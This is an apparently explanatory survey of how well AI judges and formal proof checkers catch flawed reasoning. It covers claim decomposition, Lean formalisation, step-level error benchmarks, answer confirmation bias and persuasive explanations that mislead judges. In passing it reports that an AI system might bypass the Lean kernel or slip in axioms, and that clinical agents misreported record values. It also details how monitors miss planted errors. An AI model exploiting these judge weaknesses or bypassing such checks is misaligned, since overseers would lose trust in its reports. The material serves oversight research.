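Many automated fact-checking systems split a claim into parts, check each part against evidence, and combine the results. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the best argument for splitting. If a claim makes three assertions and the evidence strongly supports two of them, a model that judges the whole claim at once may overlook that the evidence contradicts the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same kind of mistake when a system didn't split a complex claim and accepted it on partial evidence.

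Splitting a claim into parts helps in such cases only if a suitable rule combines the verdicts on the parts. A majority vote would accept the claim, because two parts are supported and only one is contradicted. *CREDENCE* describes a stricter rule, under which one refuted part refutes the whole claim and one uncertain part leaves it uncertain.

Splitting claims and checking the parts separately has had mixed results, as Kekatos and colleagues note in their survey. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into two to four facts each and accepted a claim only if a document supported all of them. GPT-4's performance barely changed, some specialised checkers improved and others got worse, and the cost rose two- to fourfold. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made models worse at checking numerical claims, mainly because some sub-questions were about side issues and led the model away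 from the central fact.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the mixed results. On the PHEMEPlus collection, splitting claims raised the F1 score by about 0.06 when each sub-claim came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when all sub-claims shared the evidence for the whole claim. On another collection, adding sub-claims without labels or evidence of their own lowered the score by about 0.07. Splitting a claim seems to help when it leads the checker to better evidence, and otherwise mostly adds chances for error.

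*Cherry-pick Override* tested splitting up the evidence instead of the claim. A model judge first listed the items for and against a claim, without giving a verdict. The same model then received the claim, the evidence and its own list in a fresh conversation, and gave a verdict. Three of four judges became less likely to pick a side when the evidence conflicted. One of them, GPT-5.6 Terra, also became more likely to report conflict in one-sided cases, doing so in 20 percent of them instead of 9 percent. The open model gpt-oss-120b improved without a measurable increase in this error. This is encouraging for an overseer because the judge considers everything together before giving a verdict.

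### When a computer checks every inference

Machine-checked proof takes the separate judging of steps as far as it can go. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Its core program, the kernel, checks each inference against fixed rules. Fluent writing can't influence the kernel, and it rejects any proof that contains an invalid inference. This applies the weakest-link rule without relying on judges who tire or disagree, so a sound argument is no longer likely to fail just because it is long.

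In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem places each of them in one of 18 infinite families or among 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, maps the proof and its sources.

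The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and omitted conditions. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps to show that nothing is missing from the list. Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it another way. So for forty years mathematicians could reason correctly from the theorem, and checking their own inferences would not have revealed that its published proof was broken.

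An overseer can rely on the kernel's approval only if the kernel actually checked the proof. Testa (2026), in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, warns that an AI system might bypass the kernel or slip in new axioms, and recommends external programs that replay the proof. An overseer can automate those checks, but it is harder to automate checking whether the formal statement matches what its author meant.

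Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem. A natural attempt to state it is that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$,

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Someone would soon notice this mistake, since no proof of the statement could pass. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove would go unnoticed for longer.

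Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Xena reports no human who claims to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully, and considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof does rule out a faulty definition that left a real group off the list, since the theorem would then be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But if a definition were too loose, the theorem would be true but weaker than intended, and the proof would still pass. Testa finds that AI-written definitions and statements are generally more prone than human ones to such mismatches with the intended meaning. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, carries a notice that people still need to verify that its statements are faithful.

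Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. By Xena's count, 290 theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper offers a proof of Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI never claimed that it had. But a reader who assumes Lean has checked the main theorem because the paper comes with checked code makes the same mistake as the judge who approves the drug because the counts are right.

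Outside mathematics, even more of the risk lies in the translation into formal language. Kekatos and colleagues warn that a faulty translation can produce a "confidently wrong certificate", which is worse than no certificate because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not. Lean could easily verify that 90/100 is greater than 160/200. But to verify that the drug helps, someone would first have to define "helps" and decide which patients to compare, and Lean can't check whether those choices are right.

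## How well do model judges find the flawed step?

Few people write their arguments in Lean, so an overseer who can't check every step usually asks another AI model to do it. That judge needs several abilities that are easily confused. On the shopping bill, a judge that says only that the total can't be \$165 has detected an error. A judge that also points to the multiplication in line 1 has located the error, which researchers call localisation. If the judge also flags the correct price of the lamps, it has raised a false alarm, and the overseer loses a correct step.

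### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, ten of them wrong, and a judge flags twelve steps, eight of which really are wrong. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 8/12 or 0.67. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the judge flags, here 8/10 or 0.80. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.73$$

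The other four flags are on correct steps, so the judge wrongly flags 4.4 percent of the 90 correct steps. If the same judge read 1,000 steps, of which ten were wrong, and flagged steps at the same rates, it would flag eight of the wrong steps and 44 of the 990 correct ones. Its precision would fall to 8/52, or 0.15. The judge would be no worse than before, but it would have more correct steps to flag by mistake, as it would in any misleading argument that consists mostly of correct steps.

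### Naming the error is harder than noticing it

Recchia and colleagues tested detection and localisation separately with the FindTheFlaws datasets. Eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, classified each solution as correct or flawed, then described any error. A version of Claude checked whether the description matched an expert's.

The F1 scores in the table treat "correct" as the category to find, so a judge can score well above zero by approving everything. The second column gives the score for approving everything, which follows from the number of correct and flawed items in each dataset. The model scores are the best that any model achieved on each task.

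| Dataset | Approving everything (F1) | Best model (F1) | Expert (F1) | Best model, naming the error | Expert, naming the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond Plus) | 0.67 | 0.80 | – | 0.69 | 0.79* |
| Mathematics and science theorems | 0.67 | 0.87 | – | 0.87 | 0.91* |
| Computer programs | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Arguments about programs | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
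| Arguments that classify the program correctly for wrong reasons | – | – | – | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Law, by sentence | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Lojban (an invented language), by sentence | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Surgery, by sentence | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

\* Not a human score (see below).

On graduate science, the best model beat a judge that approves every solution by only 0.13. It named the right error in 69 percent of the flawed solutions. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones in this dataset but clearly worse at naming the error, a difference an overseer would miss by comparing only their verdicts.

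The scores for arguments about programs show a larger gap. Here the judge reads a program together with an argument about whether the program works, and has to assess the argument. When the argument reached the wrong classification, the best model named its flaw 77 percent of the time. When the argument classified the program correctly but misdescribed what was wrong with it, the figure fell to 40 percent. Human programmers fell from 60 to 26 percent, so this isn't only a weakness of models. (The next section looks at why a right answer makes faulty reasoning easier to approve.)

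In medicine, the expert scores come from a single clinician, whose description of the error matched the reference annotator's in only about a third of cases. Several clinicians working together, as they did to prepare the reference labels, might have done much better. The two starred scores come from o3, with no human involved. Recchia and colleagues gave it both the correct and the flawed solution, already labelled, and asked it to describe the first error. Its description still differed from the solution author's for about one in five science solutions. Some of the judges' apparent failures are therefore probably disagreements about what the error is. Programmers agreed so little on the hardest task that the task itself may be ambiguous.

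### The first error in a mathematical solution

On ProcessBench, where a judge has to name the first error in a mathematical solution, the F1 score is a different calculation from the ones above:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{sound}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{flawed}}$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge identifies the exact step that is wrong, and $a_{\text{sound}}$ is the share of sound solutions that it passes. A judge scores 0 if it approves every solution or finds fault with every one.

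PRMBench (Song et al., 2025) uses planted errors instead. Language models inserted specific types of errors into solutions, and people checked that each error was of the intended type.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, compare about twenty judges on each test. GPRM is their own verifier. Before it marks a step, it reads the later steps as well as the earlier ones, along with the marks it has already given. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

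| Judge | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (general model) | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| GPRM, larger version | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| GPRM, smaller version | 74.3 | 73.9 |
| GenPRM (verifier) | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o (general model) | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| Qwen verifier trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| Math-Shepherd (verifier) | 31.5 | 47.0 |

OpenAI's o1-mini leads ProcessBench by 12 points, although it is a general reasoning model from 2024. The other general models in this comparison are about as old, so current ones would probably do even better. On PRMBench, GPRM beats o1-mini. One possible reason is that GPRM's training included errors its developers injected on purpose, much like those in PRMBench, whereas ProcessBench uses errors that models made on their own. An overseer choosing a judge should probably give more weight to results on natural errors, unless the worry is an AI system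 that writes its errors deliberately.

Among PRMBench's nine categories, the larger GPRM scored lowest on circular reasoning and missing prerequisites, at 65 and 66. The drug report's flaw is close to a missing prerequisite.

Judges are worse at locating errors than at passing sound work, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* also notes, and the gap often grows with difficulty. o1-mini identified the right step in 89 percent of flawed grade-school solutions and passed 98 percent of sound ones. On the hardest of ProcessBench's four collections, those figures were 75 and 92 percent. A large Llama model fell from 73 to 28 percent on flawed solutions while still passing more than 90 percent of sound ones, so its approval is weak evidence that a solution to a hard problem is correct.

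Judges seem to locate errors better when they can see the later steps. In a test of GPRM's design, a version that saw only the steps so far identified the correct first error in 49 percent of cases, flagged the wrong step in 38 percent, and missed the error in the rest. When it could see the later steps, it flagged the wrong step in 16 percent. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues attribute most of this to solutions in which a model tries something, finds a problem and changes direction. The exploratory step looks like a mistake until the judge reads what comes next. This is one more reason to have at least one judge read the whole argument.

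### Science and logic

For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 solutions to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three people with relevant training marked the first error in each solution and discussed their disagreements over two rounds, after which the researchers kept only solutions on which a majority agreed. They tested 22 models, including verifiers and general models, and both groups were markedly worse at finding errors here than in mathematics. General models tended to flag too much, while verifiers tended to overlook errors. On these results, an overseer who switches from a verifier to a general model will catch more flaws but wrongly reject more correct steps.

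General models vary a lot in whether they flag too much or too little, though. In their physics experiment, Yeadon and colleagues had three frontier models write 237 solutions to hard questions, and 107 of the solutions contained an error. Eight judges then read the solutions without the reference answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flagged 73 percent of the flawed solutions and only 4 percent of the sound ones, while Grok 4.3 flagged 43 percent and 16 percent. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest recall, flagging 97 percent of the flawed solutions, but it also flagged 92 percent of the sound ones, so its flags barely helped distinguish the two.

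On average, the eight judges flagged a flawed solution and named the right step only 26 percent of the time. They missed the error completely in 38 percent of cases, and in the rest they pointed to a step before or after it. These averages include some weak judges, and the labels are also uncertain. When physicists and a pair of debating AI models independently named the first error, they chose the same step only 51 percent of the time. But even on the 19 solutions where all the labels agreed, the judges named the right step in only 38 percent of cases.

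### One planted error

Disagreement over labels is less of a problem when researchers insert the error themselves. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human labellers had marked every step positive. In each solution, a language model rewrote one step from the middle so that it no longer followed from the steps before it. For example, it might change "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". The other steps stayed the same.

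Three models judged the results in two ways. In one task they saw the steps up to and including the altered one, and had to say whether that last step followed. In the other they read the whole solution and had to name the step that went wrong. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the original solutions, to count false alarms:

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Judging one step* | | | |
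| Altered step flagged | 83% | 95% | 92% |
| Original step flagged | 11% | 30% | 10% |
| *Reading the whole solution* | | | |
| Altered solution flagged | 89% | 88% | 94% |
| Exact step named | 58% | 56% | 68% |
| Original solution flagged | 55% | 49% | 40% |

The judges detected an error about nine times in ten, but named the right step only 56 to 68 percent of the time. About three-quarters of their flags on altered solutions were within one step of the error, so an overseer could often use even a wrong flag to work out roughly where to look. All three judges tended to flag a step before the error, perhaps because they stopped at the first one that looked suspicious.

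The last row makes the detection rates much less impressive. GPT-4.1 flagged 89 percent of the altered solutions, but it also flagged 55 percent of the originals. PRM800K's labellers may have missed a few errors, but they are unlikely to have missed errors in half of the solutions. Many of the flags on altered solutions were therefore probably unrelated to the planted error.

If its false alarms were independent, o4-mini would flag more sound solutions by judging one step at a time than by reading them whole. It flagged only 10 percent of original steps when it judged them singly, but the solutions had a median length of 13 steps, and a sound solution of that length would get through without a flag only 24 percent of the time. When o4-mini read whole solutions, it passed 60 percent of the originals.

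The planted errors were probably easier to detect than real ones. When a model makes a mistake, its later steps usually build on it. Here the later steps still followed from the original step, so the judge could notice that the altered step contradicted the steps before or after it. Mathematical notation also helped. In the one-step task, o4-mini caught 93 to 95 percent of the alterations that only changed a number or a symbol, but 81 percent of those that reworded the step more freely. Only 37 alterations were of the freer kind, but the steps that o4-mini wrongly accepted also contained fewer mathematical symbols on average. This suggests that judges may miss more errors in arguments written mostly in words.

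Mittal and Arike also deleted steps and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70 percent of the middle steps deleted, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could see the full original and the list of deleted steps. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the 2.2 is also a model's rating. But the pattern fits the earlier experiments on omissions: an argument that reads smoothly seems complete to a judge who doesn't know what is missing.

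### Flags inside correct answers

False alarms are most common where there are the fewest flawed steps to find. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had fifteen engineering experts label every step in 300 answers written by five models. They compared these labels with scores from three process reward models, counting any step that scored below 0.5 as flagged.

The best of the three ranked steps well. Given a random correct step and a random wrong one, it scored the correct one higher about 83 percent of the time. But across all answers, experts considered only 54 percent of the steps it flagged to be wrong, and in answers with a correct final result, only 25 percent. No cutoff raised precision in those answers to 80 percent. The likely reason is the one in the 1,000-step example. Wrong steps are rarer in correct answers, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms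 than there are real errors.

An overseer who deleted every flagged step from those answers would remove three correct steps for each flawed one. The flags could still help the overseer decide what to check first.

Ordinary software did better on precision. Of the 178 wrong steps that the experts found inside correct answers, 175 were calculation errors. A program that only redoes the arithmetic shown found 43 percent of the wrong steps, and 82 percent of the steps it flagged were actually wrong.

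The program has no way to notice a false statement that leaves the numbers alone. To see whether model judges could, Gull and colleagues wrote a misstated rule or formula into each of 60 sound answers, without changing a digit, and a one-digit slip into each of 60 others. The judges had a correct derivation to compare with:

| Judge | Misstated rules caught | One-digit slips caught | Untouched steps flagged |
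|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 120 |
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 | 0 of 120 |

These judges raised no false alarms on the untouched steps, in sharp contrast to the judges in Mittal and Arike's experiment. Having the correct derivation probably explains much of the difference, and an overseer usually doesn't have one. Even with the derivation, these judges missed most of the misstated rules. Comparing numbers with a reference is evidently much easier for them than checking whether a sentence is true.

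### Noticing an error and approving anyway

An overseer can also reduce false alarms by giving the judge more evidence. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, studied AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. She took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a dose ten times too high, another patient's number, or a skipped laboratory test. Six open-weight models judged the correct runs and the faulty copies separately.

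The results below are averages over the six judges. The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much more often the judges flagged a faulty copy than the correct run it came from. A judge that flags everything gets 0 in those columns.

| What the judges saw | Correct runs flagged | Gap, final answer unchanged | Gap, final answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 54% | −1 | 0 |
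| Also the agent's actions | 39% | 46 | 16 |
| Also the data the system returned | 7% | 81 | 68 |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | 81 | 59 |

Model judges given only the final answer could not tell faulty runs from correct ones, and they flagged more than half of the correct runs as faulty. They seem to have treated steps they couldn't verify as errors. When they could compare the agent's actions with the data from the record system, nearly all of these false alarms disappeared and they caught far more real errors.

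Judges did about as well overall when they also saw the agent's own reasoning, but they were 18 points worse at catching agents that misreported a value from the record, perhaps because the explanation made the false value sound right. Source data helps an overseer more than a longer argument does.

Even when the judges could see everything, their success depended on the kind of error. The gap was 83 to 93 points for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but only 45 points for misreported values. Medical training didn't make a judge safer. Google's MedGemma, a medical version of the general model Gemma 3, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges missed none. The best single judge had an overall gap of 81 points, and combining all six judges widened it only to about 85, because they mostly missed the same errors. Adding a program with fixed rules helped more. The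 program alone caught 71 percent of the faulty copies and a majority vote of the judges caught 87 percent, but together they caught 97 percent.

As in engineering, a judge's warnings are less reliable when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if one run in a hundred contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be right. The tasks were also short and ran in a single simulated system, with errors she had planted, so the rates may not carry over to a real hospital.

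Judges noticed some of the errors they were counted as missing. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that judges gave for calling a run safe. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the value the agent reported contradicted the patient's record, but still approved the run. Similarly, Gemini spotted the student's early mistake and still awarded most of the marks. Better error detection would not have helped in Ghafouri's nine cases, because the judge had already described the error. The overseer could instead ask the judge to list every contradiction it finds, then apply a separate rule for which ones are serious enough to reject the result.

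## Do the answer and the argument distort each other's marks?

Suppose a judge works out the shopping bill, gets \$155, and then reads a solution that also ends in \$155. The judge already knows the total is right and may be tempted to skim the steps. Answer confirmation bias is a judge's tendency to approve reasoning because its final answer is right. The argument can also affect what the judge thinks of the answer. A judge who hasn't worked out the bill may accept a wrong total of \$165 because every line leading to it sounds sensible. In both cases the overseer wanted separate marks for the answer and the argument, but the judge let one decide the other.

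### Right answers with bad reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested judges on 1,001 mathematical solutions that had a right answer and a deliberate flaw in the reasoning. They call the dataset VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". It contains four kinds of flaw, illustrated here with the shopping bill:

| Flaw | How the researchers made it | What it would look like on the bill |
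|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Deleted a fact from the question but kept the solution | The question never gives the price of a lamp, and the solution uses \$9 |
| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in random order | The total comes first, and the price of the boxes comes last |
| Missing step | Removed an essential step | The solution goes from \$110 to \$155 without pricing the lamps |
| Circular reasoning | Had a language model assert the answer in academic language | "The total is \$155, since \$155 is the only amount consistent with the order" |

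The judges graded each solution from 0 to 3. A judgement counted as correct if it gave a sound solution a 3 or a flawed solution less than 3. As controls, the same models solved the original problems, graded sound solutions to them, and graded flawed solutions that also had wrong answers.

All nine models did well on the controls. They solved at least 94.7 percent of the problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5 percent of the sound solutions, and marked down at least 97.4 percent of the solutions with wrong answers. They did much worse when a flawed solution had the right answer. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, marked down only 25.2 percent of these solutions. GPT-5 marked down 51.6 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 percent, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4 percent.

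A Gemini model had written the solutions with wrong answers, so the judges might have recognized them by its style. The researchers had it write 240 new ones in the style of the original solutions. The five retested judges still marked down 89 to 99.6 percent of the new ones.

Sun and colleagues also gave the task to 195 American adults, who each solved three grade-school problems and graded nine solutions. They solved 80.8 percent of the problems and judged 74.5 percent of the VAIR solutions correctly, a gap of only about six points. They were better than most of the models at judging but far worse at solving. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the models also graded solutions to competition problems, on which they did worse.

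### Are shuffled and missing steps real flaws?

The models caught most of the circular solutions, but many models struggled with shuffled steps and all did poorly with missing steps. Whether those are serious failures depends on whether a judge should mark such solutions down.

One shuffled solution, to a problem about Jake watching a long television show over several days, starts by adding up hours that later lines work out. Every line is true, and together they contain everything needed to reach the answer. GPT-5.4 called the strange order "not ideal", found no real logical flaw, and gave full marks. The solution is incoherent in Lee and Hockenmaier's sense because it uses results before deriving them, but an overseer who only wants to know whether the answer has good support could reasonably accept it. Still, GPT-5.4 ignored its instructions, since one of its grading examples was a shuffled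 solution that got 1 out of 3 for its order.

Missing steps are harder to classify. Henry makes a 60-mile bicycle trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. One solution finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states, without showing the subtraction of 15, that he rode 25 miles between the stops. DeepSeek R1 identified the omission but gave full marks on the assumption that the student had done the subtraction mentally.

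Teachers would probably disagree about that grade. The instructions told judges to penalise logical leaps, but none of the graded examples had a missing step, and the human participants did only about as well as guessing on this kind of flaw. Nearly every argument leaves out steps that readers can supply, and here they can supply the missing step from the question. An overseer should worry about the habit of assuming that some step fills the gap. A judge with this habit will assume that the two groups in the drug report were equally ill.

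Missing premises are a cleaner test, because if a solution uses a price the question never gave, that price is made up. Most of the circular solutions are also clearly bad, but some are debatable. One attributes Jeff's 20 toy trucks to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and adds that 20 trucks and twice as many cars complete the set of 60. GPT 6 Astra was too generous in giving it full marks and crediting the student with an equation the student never wrote. Still, 20 trucks and 40 cars do make 60, so the solution contains a correct check of its answer.

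The overall scores therefore probably exaggerate how often these judges would approve reasoning that an overseer should reject. That exaggeration doesn't fully account for the bias, because the same judges caught nearly all the flawed reasoning when the answer was wrong.

### How the answer influences the verdict

To find out why judges approved flawed solutions, Sun and colleagues first had another model sort the judges' written explanations by whether the judge solved the problem itself before looking at the steps, and by how it treated the flaw. Judges often solved the problem first. They then either missed the flaw or, as with Henry's trip, noticed something odd and invented a justification for it. The invented justifications largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. The exact proportions are uncertain, because the sorting model agreed with the researchers on only about three-quarters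 of 100 examples.

A model's written reasoning may also not reflect how it reached its verdict, so the researchers examined four open models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity. They trained a probe on solutions that the open model GPT-oss-20B had judged correctly. On new solutions of that kind, the probe distinguished sound from flawed reasoning about 89 percent of the time. On flawed solutions that had fooled the model, it was right less than half the time. As the model evaluated those flawed solutions, the probe's estimate of the chance that the reasoning was sound rose from about 50 percent to over 80 percent.

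The researchers also trained a probe with the fooled cases included and broke down its results by type of flaw. These are the shares of flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B and the probe detected:

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B's verdict | Probe on its internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| Missing premise | 68% | 66% |
| Shuffled steps | 23% | 84% |
| Missing step | 41% | 57% |

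The model's internal activity contained plenty of information about the jumbled order, but the verdict seldom reflected it. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign of answer confirmation bias. The model may instead have detected the jumbled order and treated it as harmless, much as GPT-5.4 did in writing. For missing premises, the probe detected no more than the model's verdicts did, so the model seems to have missed them.

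In the last experiment, the researchers gave a model a copy of a solution with the answer increased by one and recorded the model's internal activity at the position of the answer. They then gave it the original solution but substituted the recorded activity at that position, a technique called activation patching. This turned between 52 and 86 percent of the mistaken approvals into rejections, depending on the model. The reasoning was unchanged, so the answer itself was affecting the verdict.

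But a judge has good reason to reject a wrong answer. In one case, GPT-oss-20B had approved a circular solution to an algebra problem. After the patch, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21. So the experiment doesn't show whether a judge who couldn't rely on the answer would find the flaw in the reasoning.

Verifiers trained to score steps have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues built a small Qwen verifier that flagged 94 percent of the solutions with wrong answers, but only 68 percent of the VAIR solutions and 21 percent of the sound ones. It caught about half of the missing steps, and the other judging models in the same test caught fewer. Sun and colleagues suspect that labels from sampled continuations are partly responsible. A strong model can usually fill in a missing step and still reach the right answer, so the step after the gap gets a good label.

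### One wrong number in a long solution

Developers often measure a model by whether at least one of several attempts at a problem gets the right answer. If $c$ out of $n$ attempts are right, the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts includes a right one is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@k gives a lucky guess as much credit as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning. Chain-of-thought Pass@k (CoT-Pass@k) is meant to exclude lucky guesses. It uses the same formula, but an attempt counts towards $c$ only if its answer is correct and a model judge approves its reasoning. The measure's accuracy therefore depends on the judge's accuracy.

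Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested that judge and two larger ones. They took 720 solutions with right answers to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. From each one, software made four altered copies, so that there were five versions. One copy had a single wrong number in the middle. Another lacked the last quarter of the reasoning but kept the answer. A third had a wrong final answer after unaltered reasoning. In the fourth, the software replaced the right answer with the same wrong number wherever it appeared, so the reasoning seemed to support it. Each judge read every version three times, and the majority decided. These are the shares that the judges accepted:

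| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill (the measure's own judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One wrong number in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter missing | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The wrong number in the middle made no measurable difference to any judge. That may be partly reasonable, because most solutions ran to thousands of words and the lines after the altered number still used the correct one, so a reader could take the change for a typo. Taşaltı and colleagues also didn't check by hand whether each altered number mattered to later steps. But the judges had instructions to look for calculation errors even when the final answer was right, and it's unlikely that nearly all the changes were harmless.

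The models' verdicts in the last two rows are harder to defend. The version with the wrong answer throughout contains more false statements than the version where only the final answer is wrong, yet V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted it more often. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. R1-distill accepted the consistent version less often, but accepted most of the wrong answers in both versions. Near misses were particularly convincing. Qwen3.6 accepted 71 percent of the consistent wrong answers within 1 percent of the right one, and 26 percent of those more than double it.

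The audit also found that, with 64 attempts per problem, CoT-Pass@k scores averaged 19.7 points lower than Pass@k scores for an older generation of small models, but only 4.1 points lower for newer ones. Qwen3.6 approved 95 percent of the newer models' right answers, compared with 62 percent of the older models'. The newer models may reason better, but Qwen3.6 misses planted errors, so the narrower gap is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

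### Explanations that sell wrong answers

In the experiments so far, judges mostly knew or could work out the right answer. A judge who can't tell whether an answer is right may rely on the argument. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested this with 14 models that can read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers varied only the explanation that came with the answer. In the main set of 180 questions, 96 of the proposed answers were wrong.

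Without an explanation, the judges rejected an average of 42.4 percent of the wrong answers. They rejected 29.7 percent when the answer came with a plain justification of 80 to 100 words, and 28.6 percent when it came with reasoning that a model had written along with the answer. Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36 to 39 percent of the time after seeing an explanation that supported it.

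The researchers also had a model rewrite the reasoning using 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to experts. On average, the rewrites worked no better than the plain justification. Explanations with more persuasive rhetoric weren't more effective either.

The effect depended on whether the explanation supported the particular answer. Vague text about "key visual elements", which could have accompanied any answer, made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter.

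Knowing the answer helped the judges but didn't fully protect them from persuasive explanations. On 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93 percent of the time, they rejected 84 percent of wrong answers when there was no explanation and 77 percent when there was a persuasive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was right on every question it answered, still rejected about 6 points fewer wrong answers when they came with a persuasive explanation.

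### Worse at telling right from wrong, or just more lenient?

Explanations also made judges less likely to reject right answers. With a plain justification, judges rejected 12.6 percent of right answers, down from 23.3 percent. So the explanations may have made judges more willing to accept any answer, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Psychologists separate these two possibilities with signal detection theory. Suppose each answer gives the judge an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong answers look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, and the judge rejects every answer that looks worse than some threshold. Discriminability, written $d'$, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The decision threshold, written $c$, is where the judge draws the line. If the judge rejects a share $R_w$ of the wrong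 answers and $R_r$ of the right ones, then

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r) \qquad\qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_w) + z(R_r)\big]$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 16 percent becomes −1. A lower $c$ means a more lenient judge. Here is how a hypothetical judge could change in two different ways:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
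|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| More lenient | 50% | 2% | 2 | −1 |
| Worse discrimination | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

Both changes let more wrong answers through. An overseer can correct for leniency by moving the threshold, for example by also rejecting answers that the judge rates only "probably correct". If the judge is bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, moving the threshold only trades accepted wrong answers for rejected right ones.

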